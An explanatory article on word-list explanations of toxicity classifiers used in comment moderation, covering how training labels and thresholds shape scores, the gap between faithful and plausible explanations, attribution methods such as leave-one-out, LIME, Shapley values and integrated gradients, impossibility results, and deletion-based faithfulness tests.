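# Word-list explanations of toxicity classifiers in content moderation

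## Word lists as explanations of toxicity scores

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or hateful, or how likely readers are to judge it so. News sites and forums use these classifiers to sort comments, and in particular to pick out the ones somebody should check. Sometimes the classifier's output includes a word-list explanation, which lists the few words that contributed most to the score or highlights them in the comment.

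*Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) quotes a typical case, a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page that raters labelled toxic: "You are a big fat idiot, stop spamming my userspace". Suppose a classifier gives this comment 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, on a site that holds back anything above 0.8. The comment goes to a moderator, the person who decides whether it breaks the site's rules, and beside it the moderator sees three words: "idiot", "fat", "stop". (The comment is real. The score and the three words are hypothetical.)

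Most people would take the words in such a list as the reason a comment was flagged, but they may not be. Even if they are, a moderator who can read the comment may learn nothing from a list with "idiot" in it. A list can also be useful to the person reading it without being accurate.

### What the score predicts

One of the standard training sets for toxicity classifiers consists of comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe how they built its companion set, on personal attacks. They extracted 63 million comments from the pages' edit history and drew a random sample, in which raters found attacks in only 0.9% of comments. To get more examples of attacks to train on, they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, taking five from around each block. Of these added comments, 16.9% contained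 attacks. At least ten crowdworkers labelled each of the 115,737 comments. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The toxicity set was built in the same way. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) reports that it contains 159,686 comments, a tenth of them toxic, which is an artificial ratio far above that of a random sample. About ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". A later rating form, reproduced in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), defines a "toxic" comment as somewhat likely to make a user leave the discussion and a "very toxic" one as very likely to. A classifier trained on such data learns to predict how raters would react. It does not learn the rules of any particular site, which the moderator has to apply.

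Ten raters rarely agree, so their votes have to be combined into one label. Wulczyn and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. If seven of ten raters see an attack, the label can be 1, the majority view, or 0.7, the fraction of raters who see one. The choice changes the meaning of the scores. A classifier trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would call the comment an attack, while one trained on fractions estimates the share of raters who would. Training on fractions also produced the better classifier, even at predicting the majority label. Other researchers have used other rules. In *Towards non-toxic landscapes*, a comment counts as toxic if more than two raters call it toxic and they outnumber the raters who call it healthy, so three votes are enough when the other seven raters choose "neither".

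Perspective API, a free service from Google's unit Jigsaw and for years the best-known toxicity classifier, is trained on comments labeled with the fraction of raters who found them toxic. According to a copy of its developer documentation on ModsysML's *Google* page, between three and ten people rate each comment, and six toxic votes out of ten make a label of 0.6. Another passage of the documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, says that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic. That interpretation is probably too exact, because *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a critical review of research that relied on the service, describes the scores as uncalibrated. Scores of 0.8 therefore do not reliably mean that 80% of readers would object to the comments.

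### From a score to a decision

Flagging comments by score requires a threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 so that wrong flags and missed attacks would be about equal in number, which would bring the total number of flags close to the number of attacks. At this threshold, the classifier's precision (the share of flagged comments that raters also considered attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that it flagged) were both 0.63. It wrongly flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but because these outnumbered attacks by about a hundred to one, the errors made up 37% of all flags.

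Sites choose different thresholds for moderating comments. Perspective's documentation suggests that a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest, whereas a publisher with a large team could read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. Coral, which makes commenting software for news sites, set its default at 0.8. A comment that scores 0.85 can therefore be held for review on one site and published immediately on another. At best, a word list can explain the score, but whether a comment that scores 0.81 is flagged also depends on the threshold the site chose.

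There may be no good threshold for moderating without people. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on 540,000 tweets in eight languages that native speakers had annotated. No classifier combined high precision with high recall at any threshold, and the language model GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern. The scores still ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that classifiers should be used to select what people review, and that people should make the decisions. Perspective's documentation also advises against fully automated moderation. Under this arrangement, a person reviewing a flagged comment might want to know why it was flagged.

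### The moderator and the writer

Commenters, as well as moderators, might see a word list. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes a system in which Perspective scores each comment. If the score is over the threshold, the commenter gets a warning and can change the text. If the new version scores below the threshold, it is posted as normal. If not, it goes to a moderator, who sees the toxicity score and accepts or rejects the comment. Commenters never see the score and get only one chance to reword, which makes the system harder to game, as Coral's *toxic avenging* explains.

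The moderator and the writer need different things from an explanation. The moderator is deciding whether the comment breaks the rules, and a list might help by pointing to the offending part of a long comment or by exposing an obvious classifier mistake. (Perspective already offers a coarser way to find the offending part, a separate score for each sentence.) The writer is deciding what to change, and will read the list as advice. If the warning lists "idiot" but the classifier was mostly responding to something else, the comment may still score above 0.8 after the writer removes the word. Coral's rule allows only one revision, so the writer cannot try again.

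Moderators and writers also differ in how long they can wait for an explanation. For a moderator, "real time" means seconds, and because the comment is already in a queue, the software can prepare the explanation before anyone opens it. A prompt that appears while someone types, or when they press the post button, has to arrive in under a second. By default, Coral's *talk plugin toxic comments* waits 300 milliseconds and then skips the toxicity check. A word list for the writer has to fit a similar time limit. This matters because some attribution methods, the procedures that assign each word its share of the score, run the classifier many times on altered copies of the comment.

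### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier's decision depended on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here; an unfaithful one that looked odd would at least put the judge on guard.

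The same thing can happen in a comment section, though the stakes are lower. According to Perspective's documentation, its models sometimes give higher scores to comments with words like "muslim", "feminist" or "gay", because abusive comments in the training data mention those groups so often. A classifier might flag a comment containing both "gay" and "stupid" mainly because of "gay". If the list shows only "stupid", it looks sensible, and the moderator could reject the comment without discovering the bias. A list with "gay" at the top would look worse but would reveal the bias.

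A faithful explanation can also look wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku flagged a friendly reply, "I recommend you also read this awesome article", as toxic, but changed its verdict to not toxic when "they" replaced "you". A word list for this reply ought to include "you", and most moderators would assume that the list was broken. The pattern also appeared in news comments that crowd raters had judged non-toxic. Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. For the Wikipedia comment above, a list of "idiot", "fat" and "stop" could therefore look right and still omit a word that contributed heavily to the score.

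An explanation is useful if it measurably improves what people do with it, for example by helping moderators judge more accurately or faster, or helping writers find better wording. This can't be assumed, because explanations did not improve accuracy in experiments where people judged comments. Even an improvement would not prove that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, and they would do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

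Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who don't know how the model works can only report whether the explanation looks convincing, and people who do know wouldn't need it. They also object to scoring explanations against words that humans have marked as correct. Those words show what the model should have relied on, but a faithful explanation of a wrong decision has to show the wrong reasons the model actually used.

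An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, but Jacovi and Goldberg think a yes-or-no test of this is too strict. Highlighting words, they note, assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Language often violates this assumption. In "you are not an idiot", the effect of "idiot" presumably depends on "not", and two separate numbers cannot fully express that. More generally, an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses information, which makes it inaccurate for some inputs. A determined critic can always find such an input, and researchers had been doing so for one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for one model, task or kind of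 input but not for another. Word lists could be quite accurate for blunt insults, for example, and poor for sarcasm. Jacovi and Goldberg left the question of how to measure these degrees as a challenge to the field.

### Classifiers in late 2026

Much of this research relies on Perspective, a classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners use it almost two billion times a day, in 18 languages. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

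*Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It lists problems with depending on Perspective, including results that shifted when Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it, and biases that outsiders could measure but not trace to a cause. An archive released with the review preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive is of limited help for word lists because it holds scores only for the original texts, and working out which words affected a closed model's score requires scoring the comment again with words removed or changed. Unless Jigsaw releases the model, as the review recommends, nobody will be able to compute a new word list for an old Perspective decision.

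Language models are taking over some toxicity classification. Discourse, the forum software company, found its toxicity classifier too strict for many communities and decided to replace it with a language model that follows a prompt, so that each forum's administrators can describe what they allow. Open moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also take the definition of harmful content from a prompt. This gives sites more control but makes flags harder to explain, because a flag now depends on the wording of the prompt as well as the comment, and a list of words from the comment leaves out the prompt.

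An attribution score measures how much a word raised or lowered a number, but a language model may return only a verdict, as GPT-5.1 did in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues. Removing a word then either flips the verdict or appears to do nothing. To get numbers, Yue and Vance used the probability of the answers "toxic" and "very toxic" from open models and asked the Claude models to rate each comment from 0 to 100.

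## How the words are chosen and what a short list leaves out

A word list is the top of a ranking of all the words in the comment, and that ranking depends, sometimes heavily, on the attribution method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to the same classifier and the same sentence from a film review. The word "eastwood" ranked highest under one method, lowest under two others and somewhere in the middle under the fourth.

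If a forum's keyword filter holds every comment that contains "idiot", the matched word is the whole cause of the hold. If a comment contains two banned words, deleting one is not enough to avoid the hold, but the filter can report both. The filter will also hold "you are not an idiot", which is a bad decision, but the matched word still fully explains it. A toxicity classifier's word list looks like a filter's list of matches, but reading it the same way is wrong to a degree that depends on how the classifier combines words and how the explanation method turned the result into one number per word.

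### Coefficients and deletions

Linear models come closest to the filter. A linear model has a fixed weight for each word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words in the comment:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $b$ is a starting value. The weight serves as the attribution score, so it requires no computation beyond scoring the comment once. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.5, deleting it lowers the score by 0.5 whatever the other words are. Many classifiers of this type pass the sum through a curve that keeps the output between 0 and 1, in which case the arithmetic is exact only before the curve. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a variant, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, which subtracts the word's average presence, so a word that appears in nearly every comment gets only a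 small attribution when it appears in this one.

In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there is no fixed weight to read off. The obvious substitute is leave-one-out deletion, which means deleting word $i$, scoring the comment again and taking the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A comment of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs of the classifier, or 11 for the ten-word Wikipedia comment about the "big fat idiot".

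Leave-one-out can understate the importance of two words when either one alone keeps the score high. Suppose a classifier gives "you idiot, you moron" a score of 0.95. Removing either insult lowers the score to 0.90, and removing both lowers it to 0.10. Leave-one-out gives each insult only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, although together they account for 0.85 of the score.

Suppose another comment contains the phrase "your kind". It scores 0.90 with both words and 0.20 if either or both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.70. These add up to 1.40, more than the comment's whole score, because deleting each word in turn counts the phrase's effect twice.

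*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) also points out that a comment with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score can move because the sentence is broken and not because of the lost word. Replacing the word with a blank marker helps only partly. Researchers often adapt the language model BERT into a classifier, and its general training includes such markers, but its later training as a classifier does not. BERT can instead fill the gap, but about half the time it picks the original word. The text is then unchanged, so a predictable word looks unimportant.

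### LIME and Shapley values

Both of the invented comments fool leave-one-out because it looks only at copies of the comment with a single word missing. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes words in random combinations. The software makes many copies of the comment, each with a random subset of its words, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's scores from the presence or absence of each word, by minimising

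$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which words it contains, and $D$ is its distance from the original. Copies that resemble the original therefore count for more. The weights of $g$ are the attribution scores. LIME also builds the shortening in: $g$ may use at most $K$ words, so the software first selects $K$ words and then fits their weights.

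The user chooses the number of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same comment can rank its words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting LIME.

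Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is very non-linear even close to the comment. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the two-insult example, if LIME sampled all four versions of the comment equally often and weighted them equally, it would give each insult 0.425. $g$ would then predict 0.71 for a comment with one insult, where the classifier's score is 0.90, and 1.14 for the full comment, which is above the maximum possible score of 1. A list of "idiot" and "moron" would still look flawless. If nearby copies were weighted more heavily, each insult's score would shift from 0.425 towards the leave-one-out value of 0.05, so even in this small example the scores depend on a weighting that readers of the list would not see.

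Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. To apply them to a comment, start with no words, add the words one at a time, and record how much the score changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

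$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out word $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words of $S$ come before $i$. In "you idiot, you moron", with the two "you"s held fixed, adding "idiot" first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90, a change of 0.80, while adding it second raises the score by only 0.05. Its average contribution is 0.425, as is that of "moron". The two sum to 0.85, the difference between the score with both insults and the score with neither. In "your kind", the first word added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.70, so each word's average is 0.35.

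These Shapley values are more sensible than the leave-one-out scores, but they can still mislead. Deleting "moron" lowers the score only to 0.90, still over a threshold of 0.8, although a writer who sees that the word contributed 0.425 might expect a score of about 0.53. For "your kind", neither the leave-one-out list nor the Shapley list shows that the two words raise the score only in combination. A hypothetical second classifier that adds 0.35 for each word, scoring 0.20 with neither, 0.55 with one and 0.90 with both, would produce the same Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.35. Deleting "kind" would lower the score to 0.55 under this classifier and to 0.20 under the original one, but a user could not tell from the Shapley values which classifier made the decision.

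With both sets of numbers, a user could learn more. For two words, the leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value equals half of

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

which measures how much the effect of one word depends on the other. It is zero for a classifier that just adds. The difference is −0.375 for the two insults, which can stand in for each other, and +0.35 for "your kind", which works only as a pair. A word list normally comes from one method, though, and often shows no numbers at all.

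Lundberg and Lee argue mathematically for Shapley values, in a version they named SHAP. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the numbers must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. LIME with its usual settings does not meet all three, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that make its regression estimate Shapley values, a method they call Kernel SHAP.

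*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen how to score a comment with some of its words missing. One can delete the words, mask them or average over plausible replacements, and each choice can give different Shapley values for the same comment and classifier.

### Gradients and attention

Deletion methods need only the classifier's scores. If the classifier is a neural network and its internals are accessible, a gradient method takes less computation. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. One ordinary run and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every word.

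A word's gradient has as many components as its embedding, often hundreds, and there are several ways to reduce them to a single number. One is to take the gradient's length, which is never negative and so doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score. Another is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $\phi_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$, which keeps the sign. Bastings and colleagues found that such details can greatly change the results.

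A gradient can also be zero for an input that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Something similar could happen when a comment contains two insults, because once the score is near its maximum, small changes to either insult hardly move it.

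Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal. For text, they recommend an embedding of all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual comment and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the components of its embedding. The path passes through the region where the score was still rising, so the attribution captures that rise even if the score is flat at the end. The attributions add up to the difference between the comment's score and the baseline's, as Shapley values do. Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, although a translation system needed up to 1,000.

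Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, starting from a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which sets the output. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". That seems right, because the output needs both inputs, as "your kind" needs both words, and dividing credit for a joint effect is partly a matter of convention.

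Attention weights need the least extra computation because the network already produces them. Many language models use attention to decide how much each word's representation draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that these weights give an incomplete picture of a word's importance because attention is only one of the routes by which a word can affect the output. In the recurrent networks they discuss, a word can also act through the memory cell and the recurrent state. Attention weights are also never negative, so a list based on them cannot show which words made the comment look less toxic.

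### What the scores cost

The methods differ enormously in how many times they run the classifier.

| Method | Runs for *n* words | Runs for 50 words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficients | 1 | 1 | weights |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 51 | scores only |
| LIME | chosen by the user | typically 100 to 5,000 | scores only |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 10¹⁵ | scores only |
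| Shapley values from 12 random orders | 12*n* + 1 | 601 | scores only |
| Gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | 1, plus a backward pass | model internals |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | model internals |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | model internals |

Exact Shapley values are feasible for a ten-word comment, which has 1,024 versions, but not for a fifty-word one, so the values are usually estimated from a sample of the orders. Suppose each run takes 10 milliseconds and the runs happen one at a time, though batching would be faster. A fifty-word comment then needs half a second for leave-one-out, six seconds for Shapley values from 12 orders and ten seconds for 1,000 LIME copies. These times are fine for a moderator's queue but too slow for a prompt with a limit like Coral's 300 milliseconds.

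Amortised explainers avoid the delay by training a second model to predict the attribution scores. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then needs only one run of the second model. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) trained such a model with an objective based on the weighted regression that defines Shapley values. On tabular and image data, it was orders of magnitude faster than estimating the values separately for each input. For text, Yang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each word's Shapley value from its embedding in the language model.

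But the second model makes mistakes of its own. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example from a restaurant review that a classifier rated negative. The accurate Shapley values gave weight to "not amazing". The amortised explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than" instead, with nothing in its output to indicate the error.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues try to identify texts for which an explainer's scores are likely to be wrong. In one method, they train 20 explainers that differ only in their random starting point and measure how much they disagree on a given text. In the other, they train a separate model to predict the explainer's error. They tested both methods on several classifiers, including one that detects toxic text in the Toxigen dataset. For that classifier, the amortised scores had an average squared error of 0.032 when compared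 with Shapley values computed from a very large number of runs. The error was under 0.007 for the half of the texts where the scores seemed most reliable.

For the doubtful texts, replacing the amortised explainer's estimates with Shapley values computed from 12 random orders made the estimates worse on the toxicity classifier, because 12 orders were less accurate than the explainer. Blending the two estimates reduced the error. A site can therefore use fast lists for most comments and slower, better ones for the rest, but it should not assume that slower lists are always better. Even a perfect amortised explainer would reproduce the problem with the method it imitates, and would still give each of the two insults 0.425.

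### Cutting the ranking to a few words

A short list leaves out most of the scored words, usually starting with those that lowered the classifier's score. Suppose "you are not an idiot" scores 0.35, against 0.10 for an empty comment, and the Shapley values are 0.60 for "idiot", −0.40 for "not" and 0.05 for the other words together. A list of the words that contributed most to the score includes "idiot" but not "not", so the classifier appears to have ignored the negation, even though the negation removed most of the insult's effect.

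A display can avoid leaving words out by shading the whole sentence. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) did this in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, using integrated gradients on a classifier for misogyny and racism. Green marked words that raised the score, and red marked words that lowered it. Their second layout lists the words with the highest total scores over the entire training set, so it would be the same for every comment flagged as misogynistic. This list describes the classifier in general but doesn't explain the decision on a particular comment.

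Even a full set of signed scores leaves out word order. "Attack the idea, not the person" and "Attack the person, not the idea" contain the same words, so a list of "attack" and "person" would fit either. Bastings and colleagues built an artificial rule of this kind, in which the order of two special tokens determines the label. A list that names both tokens is correct for either order but does not explain why the labels differ. In a real case they describe, classifiers trained on film reviews learned to ignore most of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" signals a bad review only as part of that phrase, so a reader who sees "3" and "10" in a list has to guess the rule. Bastings and colleagues conclude that attribution scores show neither a model's logic nor the interactions between words.

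A short list also leaves out part of the score. Suppose the comment about the "big fat idiot" has a score of 0.93 and an empty comment scores 0.05. The Shapley values of the comment's ten words must add up to the difference, 0.88. If "idiot" has 0.40, "fat" 0.12 and "stop" 0.08, the three listed words cover 0.60, or 68% of the total. The other seven words share the remaining 0.28, an average of 0.04 each. None of them looks important alone, but together they contribute more than "fat" and "stop" combined. The list could include the 68% figure to show readers how much of the score it covers.

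Percentages of the total score stop making sense when some words lower it. In "you are not an idiot", the word "idiot" accounts for 240% of the total of 0.25. Reporting words that raise the score separately from words that lower it would solve this, but the result would no longer be much like a simple list. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adapting the number of words to what the user can handle, so the limit depends on the reader's patience rather than on how many words the classifier used.

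### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known negative result on whether a better way of computing the scores could solve these problems. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends on its own function alone.

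In the theorem, a user wants to know how the model behaves near an input, for instance whether increasing one feature would raise the output or lower it. The user sees only the attribution scores. Call the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour the specificity and the chance of correctly recognising the other the sensitivity, each in the worst case over all the models that behave that way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

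$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would do equally well.

The proof works by fixing any chosen behaviour near the input and changing the model further away, in the region that the baseline covers. Because the attributions must add up to a difference from the baseline, these distant changes affect them and can give a feature's attribution any value. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if, near the input, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

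For the theorem to apply, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include the altered ones, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size easily meet. The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must reach beyond that neighbourhood. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof could be extended to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word has only two, present or absent. That leaves no distant region in which to alter the model, so the theorem does not directly cover word lists computed by deletion. Integrated gradients is closer to the theorem's setting because it works on embeddings, which are continuous, but a writer who edits a comment swaps whole words rather than making small changes to embeddings.

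The theorem is also a worst-case result. Without further assumptions the scores guarantee nothing, but a particular list may still be correct, and the scores may be more reliable for trained classifiers than for constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. None of the experiments used text, so it is unclear how far the results apply to toxicity classifiers.

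The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for infinitesimally small changes. The user can also always query the model itself. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms.

For words, the direct approach takes far less computation. Deleting "moron" from a comment and scoring it again shows whether the comment would pass without the word, and takes one run. Testing every pair of words in a fifty-word comment takes 1,225 runs and would expose both the two insults and "your kind". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then testing for that. This suits a writer with one chance to revise, whose question is unusually clear.

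*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a second impossibility result. Scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, whereas the result from Bilodeau and colleagues needs fairly complicated functions. But *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. For "your kind", a grouped list would have one entry, the whole phrase, with a score of 0.70. This list is still short, and it correctly describes what the classifier did. Finding the right groups is hard, because the number of possible groups grows as fast as the number of versions of the comment.

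### Necessary words and sufficient words

Balkır and colleagues argue that part of the problem is that "important" can mean two things. A word is necessary if the verdict would change without it, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the verdict however the other words changed. A single attribution score does not clearly separate the two. With a threshold of 0.8, each insult in "you idiot, you moron" is sufficient but not necessary, while "your" and "kind" are each necessary but not sufficient.

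The paper's example is "I hate women". In a good hate speech classifier, "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not enough to make a sentence hateful. Its necessity should be fairly high, because replacing it with "oranges" gives a sentence that is not hate speech.

One method scores each word by its necessity and sufficiency, both defined as probabilities over texts similar to the comment. Necessity is the probability that replacing the word flips the classifier's verdict, given a text that contains the word and gets the same verdict as the comment. Sufficiency is the probability that inserting the word produces the comment's verdict, given a text that lacked the word and had the opposite verdict. The method blanks out random sets of words and uses a language model to fill the gaps, producing about 100 altered versions per word. It estimates necessity from versions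 that replace the word, and sufficiency from versions that keep it but change other words. The language model was trained further on harmless text only, because otherwise it might write something hateful around "women", and "women" would then seem to have caused a verdict that came from the new words.

One of their examples compares two sentences under the same classifier. In "These women disgust me so much", the necessity of "women" is 0.99 and that of "disgust" is 0.96, but their sufficiency is only 0.30 and 0.37. The prediction depended on both words together. When "Muslims" replaces "women", the identity word has a necessity and sufficiency of 1, and the necessity of "disgust" drops to 0.20, so the classifier was responding almost entirely to "Muslims". A two-word list could easily show the identity word and "disgust" for both sentences, and a moderator would not see the problem in the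 second.

Balkır and colleagues tested whether the scores predict real errors. They trained six classifiers, three on labels for hate speech and three on labels for abuse in general, and computed the scores on openly hateful test sentences about women and Muslims. They also counted false alarms on harmless sentences. In the classifier from the example above, "Muslims" had an average sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" 0.29. That classifier flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, such as "I live with two Muslims", and 2% of those about women. Low necessity went with a different error. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both identity words flagged 37% of sentences that abused objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

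SHAP and LIME missed some of these differences. Two of the classifiers trained on abuse labels had nearly the same average SHAP value for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37. But the word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first, which wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and 0.41 in the second, which wrongly flagged 22%. LIME gave "Muslims" an average score of about zero in another classifier that also wrongly flagged 78% of these sentences. The comparison covers only six classifiers, two identity words and short sentences built from templates, so it provides little evidence about long, messy comments.

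## Tests that delete the listed words

If a classifier flagged a comment because of three words, deleting them should lower the score, and the three words alone should still score high. Anyone who can run the classifier can check both. These checks test faithfulness rather than plausibility, because they don't depend on whether the list looks right to people.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

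DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the formulas that most researchers still use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, on tasks such as judging film reviews and checking factual claims. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for the comment $x$, and let $r$ be the listed words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

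where $x \setminus r$ is the comment without the listed words. A faithful list should have high comprehensiveness, because the score collapses without its words. It should have low sufficiency, because its words alone keep the score up. (The second name is confusing, since a low number means that the words *are* sufficient.) Negative comprehensiveness means that the score rose when the words went, which is odd if they were the reason for it.

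The two invented comments from the previous section show why both measures are needed. In "you idiot, you moron", either insult alone keeps the score near its maximum, while "your kind" scores high only when both words are present. Any other words in the comments stay in place.

| Comment | List | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you idiot, you moron" | "idiot" | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
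| "you idiot, you moron" | "idiot", "moron" | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "your kind" | "kind" | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| "your kind" | "your", "kind" | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

The list "idiot" passes on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness, while the list "kind" does the opposite. Both two-word lists pass both tests, so using the two measures together catches either type of incomplete list. But any one-word list for the first comment would score at most 0.05 on comprehensiveness. That low score is due to the list's length, so a better attribution method would not raise it.

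### Averaging over list lengths

An attribution method ranks tokens (the units into which a model divides text, often whole words), but someone has to choose a cutoff. To avoid depending on one cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They use the same cutoffs and averaging for sufficiency.

Averaging makes the numbers harder to interpret. Over lists of one and two words, the two insults get an average comprehensiveness of 0.45 and an average sufficiency of 0.025. "Your kind" gets 0.70 and 0.35. Neither ranking could be improved, so the differences come entirely from how the classifier combines the words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a similar problem with sufficiency, which researchers use to rank attribution methods even though nobody knows what a high or low value means by itself. The paper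 also reports that sufficiency mostly captured the effect of the words outside the list.

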